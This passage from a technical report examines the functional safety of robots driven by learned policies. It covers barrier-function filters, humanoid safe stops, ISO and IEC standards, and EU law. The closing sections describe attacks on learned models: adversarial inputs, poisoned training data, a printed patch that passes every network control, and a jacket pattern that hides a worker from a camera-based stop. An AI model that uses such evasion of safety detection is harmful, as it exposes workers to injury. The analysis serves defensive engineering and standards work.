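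γ must be small enough for the arm to brake as the filter requires. An arm that follows the limit exactly must decelerate at γ*u*. At 1.0 m/s, γ = 2 requires 2 m/s², which is within the example arm's 2.5 m/s². With γ = 3 the filter would require 3 m/s², which the arm cannot deliver, and the guarantee would fail even though the calculation was correct. The guarantee also assumes an accurate model and an accurate measurement of *x*.

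TR 5469 adds that the safe regions tend to be conservative, because this kind of filter does not actively bring the system back towards safer states. It suggests using the barrier to trigger a switch to a conventional controller.

### A filter built on the ISO 10218 limits

Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, built speed and separation monitoring into such a filter. Their *h* is the smallest distance they predict between person and robot during an emergency stop, minus 0.25 m. They assume the robot carries on for 0.15 s and then brakes at 2.5 m/s², while the person's acceleration stays constant. The conventional formula uses a fixed approach speed of 1.6 m/s, so it slows the robot even when the person is standing still.

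The researchers simulated a pick-and-place task for 15,000 seconds with each of three controllers, using the same recording of a person's movements:

| Controller | Laps completed | Waypoints reached | Average speed relative to plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional speed limit | 41 | 100% | 0.15 |
| Barrier filter, free to leave the path | 994 | 62.91% | – |
| Barrier filter, kept close to the path | 789 | 92.91% | 0.81 |

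The filter that stayed close to the path completed 19 times as many laps as the conventional limit, but its average speed was only about five times as high. If laps rose in proportion to speed, the conventional controller should have completed about 146, not 41, so something other than speed must account for part of the gap. Even a fivefold difference would matter a great deal to a factory.

The evidence on safety is weaker. Parma and colleagues also ran the filter on a real UR10e arm, with a camera that tracked 18 points on the person's body. At times *h* was negative while the arm was still moving towards the person, a state they call potentially hazardous. The arm could not reverse quickly enough when the person approached fast. They conclude that the framework "mathematically guarantees safety", but this holds only as long as the robot can keep *h* from going negative. They say a margin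 larger than 0.25 m would help. It would also reduce the number of extra laps.

The filter recalculated the command 500 times a second, and in 0.0004% of cycles it did not find a solution in time and repeated the previous command. At that rate, it would repeat a command about seven times an hour. One repeat lasts only 2 ms and is probably harmless, but using the filter as a safety function would require an argument that long runs of consecutive delays never occur. The software was written in Python and ran on a desktop processor, and the paper does not claim a PL.

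If an integrator added this filter to the example cell but kept a conventional speed limit as a backstop, the cell would lose most of the benefit, because the filter completes more laps by moving the arm when the conventional rule would slow or stop it. To keep the gain, the filter and its camera would have to meet PL d themselves. Body tracking of this kind normally relies on a neural network, so the safety function would then include a learned component, even with the learned policy outside it.

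The study also filtered a planned path, which, unlike a VLA's output, does not change in response to the filter's corrections. A VLA's errors may compound if the filter pushes the arm into positions that no demonstrator visited. Yang and colleagues recommend testing the policy together with the filter and recording how often the filter intervenes and how much it changes the commands. They caution that frequent intervention does not by itself indicate danger, since a design may rely on it.

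### How a poor policy raises the demand rate

A supervisor protects people from bad commands but does not make those commands less frequent. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026) observe in *What "Safe Robot" Means* that a robot that acts as intended 99% of the time still makes 100 mistakes in 10,000 movements. At 60 parts an hour, an error rate of 1% per part would give the example cell a mistake every 100 minutes on average, and many of those mistakes would bring the worker into the scanned zone. HSE warns that if a non-safety controller's failures raise the demand rate on the safety system, they can increase the overall chance that the system fails to protect someone, and it tells designers to take those failures into account.

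A simple model shows how much this matters. The example cell's scanner stop has a PFH of 2.9 × 10⁻⁷. Suppose a technician tests the stop after every 24 hours of running, and that a dangerous fault stays hidden until either the next test or the next visit. If visits occur at random at a rate of *D* per hour and the tests are *T* hours apart, the chance that someone walks in before the test reveals the fault is:

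P = 1 − (1 − e^(−*DT*)) / (*DT*)

For a thousand cells that each run 6,000 hours a year, this gives:

| Visits | Chance that a visit comes before the test | Unprotected visits a year, all cells |
|---|---|---|
| One in 1,000 hours | 1.2% | 0.02 |
| One an hour | 96% | 1.7 |
| Six an hour | 99% | 1.7 |

The last column counts only the first visit after each fault, and not every such visit would end in an injury. Raising the visit rate from one per 1,000 hours to one per hour increases the number about eightyfold, even though the scanner is unchanged. Raising it further to six per hour makes almost no difference, because at one per hour, someone already visits between nearly every fault and the next test. An integrator who assumes frequent visits from the start has therefore already accounted for most of this increase.

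Frequent visits have other drawbacks that this model leaves out. Each visit ends with a restart, which is dangerous if a second person is still inside. Workers who lose production six times an hour also have a motive to bypass the scanner.

### Hazards that speed and distance limits miss

The scanner, the speed limit and the barrier function deal with where the arm and people are and how fast they are moving, but none of them accounts for what the arm is holding.

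A supervisor that measures only force would treat contact with a carried blade and contact with a flat surface as equal if the force were the same, even though the blade exerts far more pressure. Pressure is force divided by area, *p* = *F* / *A*, so a force of 50 N on a flat surface of 1 cm² gives 50 N/cm². The same force on a blade edge 20 mm long and 0.05 mm thick acts on 0.01 cm² and gives 5,000 N/cm². The pressure limits in ISO 10218-2 do distinguish the two contacts, and according to Hartmann and colleagues the 2025 edition adds a table of hazards from grippers and other tools. Neither the limits nor the table helps with an object that the integrator did not expect the arm to carry.

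Keeping people at a distance does not protect them from every hazard. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), the current edition of ISO 13855, does not cover hazards from emissions such as ejected solids or fluids, heat and fumes, or from parts that fall under gravity. If the example arm dropped a solid part from a height of 1.2 m while moving horizontally at 1 m/s, the part would land about half a metre away, well inside the 1.4 m. A bottle of solvent could land in the same place and break, spreading liquid and vapour. The scanner would stop the arm when a worker came to clean up, but the spill would already have happened.

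Some errors cause harm much later. A VLA might put a hot part in the tray for cooled ones, and the worker might pick it up ten minutes afterwards, when the arm is stationary. The arm would have stayed within its speed and distance limits throughout.

Design changes are usually the best remedy for such hazards. The integrator can fit a gripper that holds only the intended parts, keep blades and chemicals out of the arm's reach, or install a temperature sensor that locks the tray. Yang and colleagues suggest that a design review state which hazards the filter handles, which trigger a call for human help, and which remain outside the tested limits. For a VLA that works with varied objects, many hazards may remain outside those limits.

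### Should AI stay out of safety altogether?

Some safety specialists would keep AI out of every protective function. *Why AI Should Never be Responsible for Warehouse Safety* (EHS Today, 2026) takes this position while granting that AI can make warehouses more productive. The main argument is that an assessor can check a scanner's specification, certificate and calculated PFH, all of which remain valid however often the factory retrains its VLA. The 1997 IEC text already warned that people often underestimate the full implications of complex technology in safety systems, and noted that simpler solutions may work equally well.

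The opposing argument is that simple protection must always assume the worst. According to *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework*, integrators typically fix the robot's speed for the most restrictive possible collision at a workplace, which lengthens every cycle. The paper uses deep learning to locate people so that the robot can speed up when they are far enough away. *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency* addresses the efficiency lost when a robot slows down for a driverless vehicle as it would for a person. The most striking figure supporting this argument is the conventional controller's 41 laps in the study by Parma and colleagues, even if it overstates the loss.

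How much working time the robot loses to cautious stopping depends on how often people are near it. If the worker in the example cell stands in the scanned zone for one minute an hour, the robot loses about one-sixtieth of its working time, and hardly any factory would adopt a learned safety function to recover that. At a bench where a person and a robot work side by side all day, the same rule could make the robot useless.

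Some improvement is also possible without learned protection. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* uses a camera to record where people stand, then proposes new scanner fields and compares them with the old ones on cost, cycle time and space. The camera only informs the design, and the laser scanner still protects people. The integrator must ensure that the new fields also protect someone who walks where nobody walked during the recording.

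The two sides disagree less about the learned policy than it may seem. The productivity gains come from knowing more precisely where people are and how they are moving. This supports using learned person detection inside a safety function, but not relying on the VLA to keep its own arm away from people.

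## What if stopping the robot is itself dangerous?

The supervisors described so far rely on a stop that works without the learned policy, such as the brakes that hold the example arm still. A two-legged robot has no such stop. It stays upright because a controller constantly adjusts its joints, and it falls if the power goes off. Its safe state is therefore a balanced standstill that the controller has to maintain, which Ding and colleagues call an active safe state. They use the term "fail-passive gap" for the mismatch between this need for active control and the assumption in machinery standards that a machine without power is harmless.

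A falling humanoid is a serious hazard. Digit 5, a warehouse humanoid from Agility Robotics, weighs 129 kg and stands 1.81 m tall, according to techAU's *Agility Robotics lifts the cage*. If it toppled, it could hit someone nearly two metres away.

A VLA that chooses which box to pick up can stay outside the safety functions of such a robot, but the balancing controller has to be part of them because every stop depends on it. Under IEC 61508, balancing becomes a safety function that has to work continuously, and at SIL 2 it could fail dangerously no more than once in 114 years of operation on average. Many balancing controllers are now neural networks trained in simulation, and in robots that use them, the safety function includes a learned component.

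### Stop categories

IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, sorts stops by what happens to the power:

| Stop category | Power to the motors | Fixed arm | Two-legged robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Off immediately | Brakes stop the arm | Falls |
| 1 | On until the machine has stopped, then off | Slows smoothly, then brakes hold it | Falls at the end, unless it has reached a posture that needs no power |
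| 2 | On during and after the stop | Motors hold it still | Stands for as long as balancing works |

In *Built for the Real World*, Agility Robotics recounts that earlier versions of Digit fell whenever they lost contact with an external safety controller. The company then put a safety controller on board and added a category 1 stop. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* reports that the controller's safety functions are rated PL d. Agility still judged these measures insufficient to protect people nearby, and its deployed Digits work behind barriers.

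Ding and colleagues tentatively compare a balanced halt to stop category 1, because the power stays on while the robot stops. But their robot also needs power to stay standing after it stops, which fits category 2 better.

ISO 13850, the emergency-stop standard, allows only stop categories 0 and 1, so a robot that stands still under power (category 2) would not meet it. A fixed arm can use category 2 for a protective stop because a monitored-standstill function cuts the power if the arm moves, but cutting the power to a two-legged robot would make it fall.

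### The Siemens feasibility study

In a study published in August 2026, Ding and colleagues at Siemens built a 3 m by 1.5 m cell around a Unitree G1, a small commercial humanoid that carried a one-inch cube between two points on a conveyor. The conveyor closed off most of the cell, and a light curtain monitored the open side. If someone broke the curtain or pressed the emergency stop, a fail-safe controller sent a stop message over a wireless safety link to a software controller on the robot's computer. The software controller then commanded the walking policy to bring the robot to a balanced halt. The robot could not restart until an operator acknowledged the stop.

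Existing methods can rate the light curtain, the emergency stop and the fail-safe controller. Siemens's figures for a conventional emergency stop suggest that such a chain can reach PL e, although Ding and colleagues have not yet recalculated the figures for the devices in this cell. That rating would not cover the robot, whose computer is ordinary hardware with no safety rating. Nobody has established a dangerous failure rate or a diagnostic coverage for the walking policy.

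In the conventional design, two contactors with a known PFH halt the robot. Here the walking policy does this, and without a PFH for the policy, the total for the whole stop function is unknown. Ding and colleagues therefore claim no PL or SIL for the function. With a safety-rated computer on the robot, they could rate the receipt of the stop message, but not the halt that follows.

They did measure or set limits for the time each step takes:

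| Step | Longest time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Light curtain detects a person | 11 ms | Data sheet |
| Safety input passes on the signal | 10 ms | Configuration |
| Fail-safe controller completes a cycle | 40 ms | Measurement |
| Message crosses the wireless link | 39 ms | Measurement |
| Robot's computer receives it | 20 ms | Measurement |
| Robot reaches a balanced standstill | 1,000 ms | Measurement |

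These add up to 1.12 s, and the halt accounts for about 90% of it. Ding and colleagues give 1.1 s as the worst case, but this seems too low. The link has a watchdog timer that triggers the halt if no valid message arrives within 192 ms, so a message could take almost that long without triggering it. Replacing 39 ms with 192 ms raises the total to 1.27 s.

A person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 2.0 m in that time, which is more than the cell's shorter side. The robot may also be walking towards the curtain, which could add up to 0.6 m at an assumed speed of 0.5 m/s. Ding and colleagues limit this by restricting the robot's speed and the points it walks to, but they publish no final separation distance.

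Their plan covered eight scenarios, including someone stepping in while the robot walks, but so far they have reported stopping trials for only one, the loss of the wireless link. They broke the link in four ways, three times each, and the robot reached a stable standstill within 0.5 to 1.3 s in all 12 trials. These results are encouraging but prove little, because at 95% confidence they are still compatible with the robot falling in up to 22% of such stops. The slowest trial also took slightly longer than the combined watchdog time and longest measured halt, which total about 1.2 s, so the halt may take more than 1,000 ms in the worst case.

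If the stop command arrives while one foot is in the air, the robot usually has to finish the step before it can stand still, so an assessor has to set the separation distance for that case. Braking harder may not help, because a sudden halt can tip the robot over. Even once the robot is standing, a software fault or a lost sensor signal can make it fall, whereas an open contactor stays open without power or software.

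### Predicting whether a stop will succeed

One response is to train a second network to judge, moment by moment, whether the robot could still stop safely. In *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (Sun, Pan and colleagues, 2026), the monitor estimates this probability for each state *x* of the robot:

*V*(*x*) = P(the robot reaches a stable standing pose in time, without a fall, a collision or an overextended joint)

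The probability applies to one particular stop controller. To create training data, the researchers took states from a G1's ordinary work, ran the stop controller from each one in simulation, and recorded whether the stop succeeded. The monitor raises an alarm when its estimate falls below a threshold, so it can trigger a stop before the robot enters a state from which stopping would fail. Most failures in this task were collisions rather than falls. The legs stood still while the arms hit something nearby as they moved to the standard pose.

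On five new runs of the real robot, the monitor correctly classified 94.1% of the unsafe states but only 70.0% of the safe ones. A robot that stopped at every alarm would therefore often stop in safe states. In simulation, a stricter threshold caught 99.4% of unsafe states and accepted 62% of safe ones. Sun and colleagues argue that detection above 99% satisfies the risk-reduction requirements of SIL 2.

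That argument doesn't work. The 99.4% can't be compared with the SIL 2 limit of one failure in a hundred demands, because that limit is for functions that act less than once a year, and the monitor has to judge the robot's state continuously. The figure is also a share of simulated states, not real demands, and a SIL requires measures against systematic failures as well. Three of the Siemens researchers behind this paper also wrote the August study, where they take the more cautious view that such a monitor can reduce the risk but does not by itself support a certifiable PFH.

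In *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026), Long, Abbeel and colleagues trained a stop policy for the G1 humanoid together with two estimators. One predicts the probability that the stop will succeed, and the other scores danger from the robot's height, tilt and speed. The robot attempts an upright stop only if both estimates have been favourable for five control steps in a row (a tenth of a second). Otherwise it switches to damping, in which the joints resist motion while the robot goes down.

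The stop policy succeeded in 96.4% of 179,650 simulated stops that began from recorded human movements. The researchers tested the decision rule on another set of 16,161 simulated stops:

| | Always attempt to stop upright | Attempt only if both estimators agree |
|---|---|---|
| Upright stop succeeds | 15,364 | 13,873 |
| Upright stop fails | 797 | 31 |
| Robot goes down in damping mode | 0 | 2,257 |

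The rule prevents nearly all failed attempts, but the robot falls in 14% of stops instead of 5%. Whether this is safer depends on how much gentler a damped fall is than a fall after a failed attempt. Long and colleagues describe their damping mode as deliberately simple.

Even the 31 wrong approvals are too many for a rating. They make up 0.19% of stops. At one stop an hour, this gives 1.9 × 10⁻³ wrong approvals per hour, nearly 2,000 times the upper limit for PL d. The comparison is somewhat harsh because the simulated robot had been following speed commands of up to 3 m/s, and slower walking would improve the result.

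A lower number would still hold only for conditions like those in the test, as with any learned policy. When Sun and colleagues increased the floor friction in simulation, the share of unsafe states their monitor recognised fell from 88.8% to 74.7%.

Evidence from real robots is also limited. Long and colleagues ran 150 stops on a physical G1, and even the three easiest motions failed in 3% to 10% of attempts. They had not recorded the robot's pose, so they inferred each fall from the output of the estimators they were testing.

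### ISO 25785-1

No published ISO standard covers these robots in factories. According to BSI's summary of the proposal for a new standard, ISO 3691-4 for driverless trucks excludes them, ISO 10218 does not address the risks of mobility, and ISO 13482 for service robots does not apply to industrial settings.

ISO 25785-1 is meant to close this gap. According to ISO, it covers industrial mobile robots with "actively controlled stability", meaning robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. This includes four-legged robots and robots that balance on wheels. Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the US trade association A3, told ZDNet Korea that the committee defined the category by stability because the experts could not easily agree on what a humanoid is.

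ISO (2026) registered the newest version, a committee draft, in May 2026. It was still under committee review in September, according to TecnoAndroid's *Digit 5 di Agility Robotics si accovaccia per evitare gli urti*. If the committee reaches consensus, the text becomes a draft international standard, which needs approval from at least 75% of voting national bodies. A final draft then goes to a confirmation vote. Franklin's target for publication is about May 2028. DIN lists a parallel European version, begun in January 2026. The standard would need that version before the European Commission could list it under the Machinery Regulation.

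Even then, the standard will cover only the robot itself. Part 2, on integrating these robots into applications, is a separate project and has no text yet. Agility expects Digit 5 to be generally available by the end of 2027, so its first buyers will probably have to assess it under general machinery standards and draft standards.

### Are humanoids the wrong shape?

David Brandt, chief technology officer of the robot-arm maker Universal Robots, thinks that industry should build machines for their task rather than in human form. In *Dynamische Roboter und funktionale Sicherheit*, he argues that legs and a high centre of gravity bring instability that no designer would otherwise choose. He adds that a system's reliability is the product of its parts' reliabilities. If each joint has a 99.9% chance of lasting a year, all the joints last in 99.4% of six-axis arms, but in only 97.1% of robots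 with 29 joints, like the G1. Brandt puts a typical humanoid at about 200 degrees of freedom, which would give 82%, but that is far more than the G1's 29. A failed joint is also worse on a humanoid, because an arm can stop where it is and a humanoid may fall.

Others expect better definitions of the safe state to solve much of the problem. Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* (2026), written by a member of the drafting group, says the group wants to define safety outcomes and let manufacturers choose how to achieve them. Agility's Digit 5, unveiled in September 2026, shows what this might allow. When its sensors detect a person, a separate safety controller can make the robot walk around them, stand still or, if they come very close, sit down.

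Sitting is a promising safe state because a robot that can sit without power no longer has to balance, which makes a category 1 stop possible. The robot still has to balance while sitting down, perhaps with a 20 kg load in its hands. If sitting down took two seconds and happened once an hour, the safety function would rely on balancing for 1/1,800 of the time. That would greatly reduce the exposure to random hardware failures, but it would help less with errors in a learned controller, which may be most likely during this kind of movement. Agility also plans to use onboard AI to detect people, which adds another learned component to assess.

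A new definition can specify what a manufacturer must prove, but it can't supply the missing failure rate. Brandt's argument is strongest where a simpler machine can do the work. For example, a fixed arm could do the cube task in the Siemens cell, and two contactors could stop the arm at PL e. For work spread across a warehouse, a humanoid upper body on a wide wheeled base would keep much of a legged humanoid's reach and stay upright without power. Legs are easier to justify on stairs or in spaces too narrow for such a base, where the integrator can still keep people beyond the distance the robot could travel and fall.

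## Do the cybersecurity requirements cover attacks on the learned model?

The cybersecurity requirements for robots and machinery only partly cover attacks on the learned model. They protect the network, computers and software that a learned policy runs on, including the file that holds its parameters θ. They do little against an attacker who changes only what the camera sees. This can make the policy command a dangerous motion even though nobody has broken into the computer or altered the camera's image.

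### How safety and security became separate disciplines

*From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes functional safety as traditionally dealing with random faults and security as dealing with deliberate attacks. Functional safety also covers systematic failures, but these are also unintended.

A contactor fails regardless of who is standing nearby, but an attacker can choose both the moment and the weak point. Engineers therefore can't include attacks in the scanner stop's PFH, and no field data could supply a rate for them.

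The division was workable while safety controllers had no connection to other networks. In 2017, attackers reached the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia and tried to reprogram them with malware now known as Triton. The attack was discovered because the controllers shut the plant down.

An attack or an accident can cause the same robot failure and the same injury to a person the robot hits. Feng and colleagues give the example of a laser sensor that misses an obstacle because of an attacker's light pulse or an unlucky reflection.

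Specialists still disagree about how closely to combine safety and security. ELE Times' *The Revised Industrial Robot Safety Standard*, by an Analog Devices engineer on the ISO 10218 committee, calls it "always controversial" whether safety standards should cover security at all. One reason to keep them separate is that an assessed safety function should stay unchanged for years, while defences against attackers go out of date in months. The usual compromise is for a safety standard to require engineers to consider attacks and to refer them to security standards for countermeasures.

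### What the general safety standards require

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 already required engineers to consider malevolent and unauthorised actions in the hazard and risk analysis, and the third edition goes little further. According to IEC's summary, the final Part 1 limits its security requirements to that analysis and refers to the IEC 62443 series and the ISO/IEC 27000 family for everything else, and to IEC TR 63069 for coordinating safety with security.

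The 2025 draft that BSI published was somewhat stronger. It described measures in all relevant lifecycle phases as essential once an assessment had identified a reasonably foreseeable security risk. IEC's summary does not include that sentence.

In the example cell, the integrator would list both "a technician enters the wrong coordinates" and "someone changes the scanned zone over the network" as causes of the same hazard. IEC 61508 gives detailed requirements for preventing the technician's error, but the integrator has to turn to IEC 62443 for the network change.

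IEC TR 63069 sets out three principles for combining safety and security. Security measures should protect the safety functions, safety measures should not weaken security, and the two should be compatible. For instance, locking a user out after three wrong passwords is reasonable on an engineering laptop, but a lockout should never delay an emergency stop. The technical report also lets the safety assessor assume that the surrounding security measures work, so the PFH calculation doesn't have to account for attackers.

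Two further documents apply this to machinery. ISO/TR 22100-4, from 2018, explains to machine manufacturers how security relates to the risk assessment in ISO 12100. That assessment covers intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. ISO/TR 22100-4 treats sabotage as outside both, so security needs a separate assessment. IEC TS 63074, from 2023, identifies the parts of IEC 62443 that matter for safety-related control systems. It addresses attacks that could leave a machine unable to operate safely. IEC notes that IEC 62061 contains no specific security measures and refers to the earlier version of IEC TS 63074.

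IEC TS 63074 covers attacks on the safety-related control system, which includes the scanner and the safety controller. The VLA is outside that system, so it matters mainly as a route by which an attacker might reach the scanner or the controller. An attack on the VLA that only made the robot throw parts around the cell would be hard to fit into the standard's scope.

### What ISO 10218 requires

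According to IDEC, both parts of the 2025 robot standard have a cybersecurity clause, numbered 5.2.16 in Part 2. According to ISO's foreword to Part 1, the new requirements cover cybersecurity only "to the extent that it applies to industrial robot safety". The standard would therefore not cover someone copying the VLA's parameters to sell them, even though this would do the factory real damage.

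Hartmann and colleagues describe what Part 1 requires of the manufacturer:

- **Access.** The manufacturer assesses cyber threats, secures the communication interfaces and provides user authentication. Encryption is necessary if the assessment finds that a threat could lead to a security risk.
- **Settings.** Software safety functions need checksums and identifiers that reveal a changed setting.
- **Safety messages.** The robot needs countermeasures against messages that are corrupted, delayed or masked. A masked message is one that passes for genuine although it comes from somewhere else.
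- **Handbook.** The manufacturer describes the functions that prevent unauthorised access and explains that users need organisational measures too.

For safety messages, Part 1 uses the three network categories of IEC 62280, a railway standard. Category 1 is a closed network with a fixed set of devices. Category 2 is more open, but the designer can rule out unauthorised access. In category 3, the designer must assume that an attacker may get in.

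A checksum that is adequate against random interference can be useless against an attacker. If interference scrambles a message at random, a 32-bit checksum misses the error about once in 4.3 billion cases. But an attacker who knows the formula can write a false message and calculate the correct checksum for it, and the receiver will accept it every time, so protection against forgery requires a secret key.

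ELE Times reports that ISO 10218 now requires a cybersecurity risk assessment and names IEC TS 63074, which refers to IEC 62443. Readers of ISO 10218 therefore need two more documents to find detailed countermeasures. The committee member would have liked more emphasis on IEC 62443. Further guidance is due in ISO's *Robotics — Safety design for industrial robot systems — Part 3*. IBF Solutions had expected it at the end of 2025, but ISO still lists it as a committee draft.

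These requirements cover who can connect to the robot, what they can change, and whether messages arrive intact, but not how a trained model responds to an unusual scene.

### IEC 62443 in the example cell

IEC 62443 is a series of standards for the security of industrial control systems, with separate parts for plant operators, integrators and component makers. Part 3-2 covers risk assessment. In simplified form, the integrator of the example cell would go through these steps:

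1. Draw the boundary of the system and list every way in, including USB ports and the link for new policy versions.
2. Estimate the worst consequence of a successful attack.
3. Group equipment with similar security needs into zones, and identify the conduits, which are the communication paths between zones.
4. Set a target security level (SL) for each zone and conduit.
5. Choose components and countermeasures that can reach the target.
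6. Check the level that the installed cell actually achieves.

The four security levels describe the attacker whom the measures should withstand:

| Level | Attacker | Possible case in the example cell |
|---|---|---|
| SL 1 | Nobody, or someone acting by accident or on a whim | A technician connects to the wrong cell and changes its settings |
| SL 2 | Deliberate, with simple means, few resources and general skills | A former employee tries an old password |
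| SL 3 | Sophisticated, with moderate resources and knowledge of industrial control | A criminal group writes malware for this robot controller |
| SL 4 | Sophisticated, with extensive resources and strong motivation | An intelligence agency sabotages the factory |

SL 2 has nothing to do with SIL 2, although buyers could easily confuse them. No security level corresponds to a failure frequency.

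The series groups its technical requirements under seven headings: identifying users, controlling what they may do, system integrity, confidentiality, restricted data flow, timely response to events, and availability. A zone can have a different target for each heading. For example, the integrity of the scanned zone's coordinates is vital, but the coordinates don't need to be confidential.

Part 3-2 requires the integrator to keep safety-related equipment in a separate zone or, failing that, to treat the whole combined zone as safety-related. The example cell might have these zones:

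| Zone | Contents | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Scanner, safety controller, robot controller with its built-in safety functions | SL 3 |
| Policy | Camera, VLA computer, operator panel | SL 2 |
| Plant | Production server, engineering laptops | SL 2 |

The conduit from the policy zone to the safety zone should carry only motion commands, so that an intruder on the VLA's computer cannot alter a speed limit. New policy versions arrive from a training server outside the cell. A risk management guide from VDMA, the German machinery makers' association, places a buffer zone between the enterprise and industrial networks. The integrator could use this buffer zone to check the digital signature on each new θ before passing it on.

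Fertigungstechnik's *More Cyber Security in Robotics* (2026) reports that the robot maker KUKA has SL 2 certification under IEC 62443-4-2, the part for components, for systems that run its iiQKA.OS2 software. In a zone with a target of SL 3, the integrator would have to add protection, perhaps a firewall that accepts only valid motion commands. The article describes benefits ranging "from controlled access to protected communication". These are useful in the example cell, but the certificate would not cover a VLA on a separate computer, and any wrong motion command the VLA sent would still come from an authorised sender.

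### Inputs that leave the software intact

Clause 8.5 of TR 5469 explains why IEC 62443 cannot fully address attacks on the learned model. The clause, as published in the Bureau of Indian Standards edition, distinguishes two kinds of malicious input.

The first kind of attack exploits an ordinary security flaw in the software. For example, an image file might state a false size, causing the program to write past the end of its memory and run the attacker's code. TR 5469 treats existing standards such as IEC 62443 as applicable to such flaws in AI systems.

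The second kind causes the model to compute a wrong output even though the software works as its programmers intended. There is no faulty line of code to correct, because the error comes from how θ processes that image. TR 5469 states that best practice and existing international standards for non-AI systems are not sufficient for these inputs.

A note in the TR 5469 clause limits the report to keeping a system functionally safe while an AI-specific threat is present, and excludes how to control malevolent action arising from a cyber threat. Feng and colleagues therefore seem too generous in crediting the report with a "decisive departure" from the historical separation of safety and security.

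TR 5469 first recommends a supervisor, as it does against other AI failures. The report then discusses ways to make the model itself harder to fool, and it is candid about their limits:

| Countermeasure | How it works | Limit noted in TR 5469 |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Developers add malicious examples, with the correct outputs, to the training data | None stated |
| Cleaning the input | A second network tries to remove the disturbance from the image | Two well-known methods have failed in some scenarios |
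| Random changes to the input | The software resizes or compresses each image slightly | Not sufficient in all circumstances |
| Several models together | An attacker has to fool more than one model | Does not always protect sufficiently |

Adversarial training on known attacks does not guarantee that a policy will respond correctly to a new one, although TR 5469 lists no limitation for this measure. TR 5469 also sets no pass mark for adversarial training or the other measures in the clause, so an assessor could not use the clause alone to decide that a policy resists attack well enough.

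According to another note, properties that protect against malicious inputs can conflict with those that functional safety needs. TR 5469 gives no example, but random resizing of input images is a plausible one. If an integrator has fixed the VLA's starting noise *z* to get repeatable outputs, resizing each image at random would remove that repeatability.

The protection a system needs depends on its surroundings, including the camera and any processing before the model. TR 5469 adds that developers may sometimes omit protection if the only possible victims are the possible attackers. That exception suits factories poorly. Suppose a neural network triggers the protective stop when it detects a person on camera, and a worker who is tired of stoppages finds a jacket pattern that keeps the network from recognising the wearer. The worker is both attacker and victim, but machine designers still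 have to consider workers who bypass protective devices, and a colleague who borrowed the jacket would also be at risk.

Attackers do not necessarily need access to the factory's own model either. TR 5469 notes that malicious inputs often work on several models, and many pretrained models are public. If the integrator fine-tuned a public VLA, an attacker could download the original and use it to prepare the attack.

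An attack can also start in training, when someone adds malicious examples to the data. Access controls help against an intruder who has to break into the training server, but not if the factory buys demonstrations that the supplier has already tampered with. A valid signature wouldn't reveal the tampering, because it only proves where the data came from.

### How a printed patch passes every network control

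Suppose someone prints a pattern that makes the example VLA misjudge where the machine door is, and sticks it on a cardboard box. The box arrives with a delivery of parts, and a worker puts it down in view of the camera.

| Control | What it checks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Firewall between zones | Whether the connection is allowed | Pass, because the camera may send images to the VLA |
| Device authentication | Whether the sender is the real camera | Pass |
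| Message integrity | Whether anyone altered the image on the way | Pass, because the patch was in the scene |
| Input validation | Whether the format is correct and the values are in range | Pass, because every pixel value is between 0 and 255 |
| Signature on θ | Whether the policy is the approved version | Pass |
| Event log | Whether anyone logged in or changed a setting | Nothing to report |

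Input validation comes closest to covering these attacks. IEC 62443-3-3 requires systems to validate the content as well as the syntax of inputs that directly affect control, and a strict assessor might argue that this includes the adversarial patch. In practice, such checks look for missing data or impossible values. A patch of 50 by 50 pixels covers 5% of a 224 by 224 image, as much as an ordinary shipping label would. A filter that rejected every unfamiliar label would stop production whenever a supplier changed its packaging.

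Ma, Guo and colleagues (2026) observe in *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* that attacks through the physical surroundings bypass digital defences and can keep working across different models and software updates. Locked doors and visitor rules would make it harder for an intruder to place the patch, but they would not have kept out the box in this example, which came in through the goods entrance.

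The consequences of an attack depend on the architecture. In the example cell, the scanner stop and the speed limit protect the worker from errors caused by a patched image as well as they do from ordinary errors. They do not protect against hazards such as a thrown part or a hot part in the wrong tray, and the patch may make these much more frequent because it stays in view all day.

If a camera network triggered the stop instead of the scanner, a patch could disable the protection. The gap in the security standards would then also be a gap in functional safety. Keeping the model out of the safety function therefore protects better against this kind of attack than anything in IEC 62443. Simple measures also help, such as a plain screen behind the work area and a rule against leaving boxes in view.

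### What EU law requires

The Machinery Regulation has two relevant requirements. One, on protection against corruption, requires manufacturers to identify the software and data critical for legal compliance and protect them against accidental or intentional corruption. The machine must also collect evidence of changes to its software. In the example cell, the scanner's settings are clearly critical, but the VLA's parameters may not be if no safety function depends on them.

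A printed patch corrupts neither software nor stored data, so this requirement probably doesn't reach it. The requirement on control systems is broader, because they must withstand, where appropriate to the risks, "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties" that lead to a hazardous situation. This wording isn't limited to attacks over a network, and a patch that made the arm throw parts at people would arguably fall under it. The regulation does not specify how a manufacturer could show that a learned model withstands such attempts.

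The European standard EN 50742 is meant to support the requirement on corruption. Manufacturers who follow it can presume that they comply with that requirement only once the Commission has listed the standard under the regulation. The September 2026 listing of ISO 10218 doesn't give them that presumption, because it was made under the old directive. A table in the European edition of Part 2 (ISO, 2025) links clauses of the standard to that directive, and its row on the reliability of control systems omits the cybersecurity clause.

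The AI Act addresses attacks on learned models most directly. For high-risk systems, it requires measures, where appropriate, against poisoned training data and inputs designed to make a model err. But the May 2026 agreement removes machinery from the Act's direct application, so a robot manufacturer may face this duty only if the Commission adds it to the Machinery Regulation.

The Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, covers most products with software and a data connection, including robot controllers. Its duties begin in stages:

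| Date | What begins |
|---|---|
| 10 December 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 11 June 2026 | Rules for the bodies that assess products |
| 11 September 2026 | Manufacturers report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents |
| 11 December 2027 | The remaining duties, including secure design and security updates |

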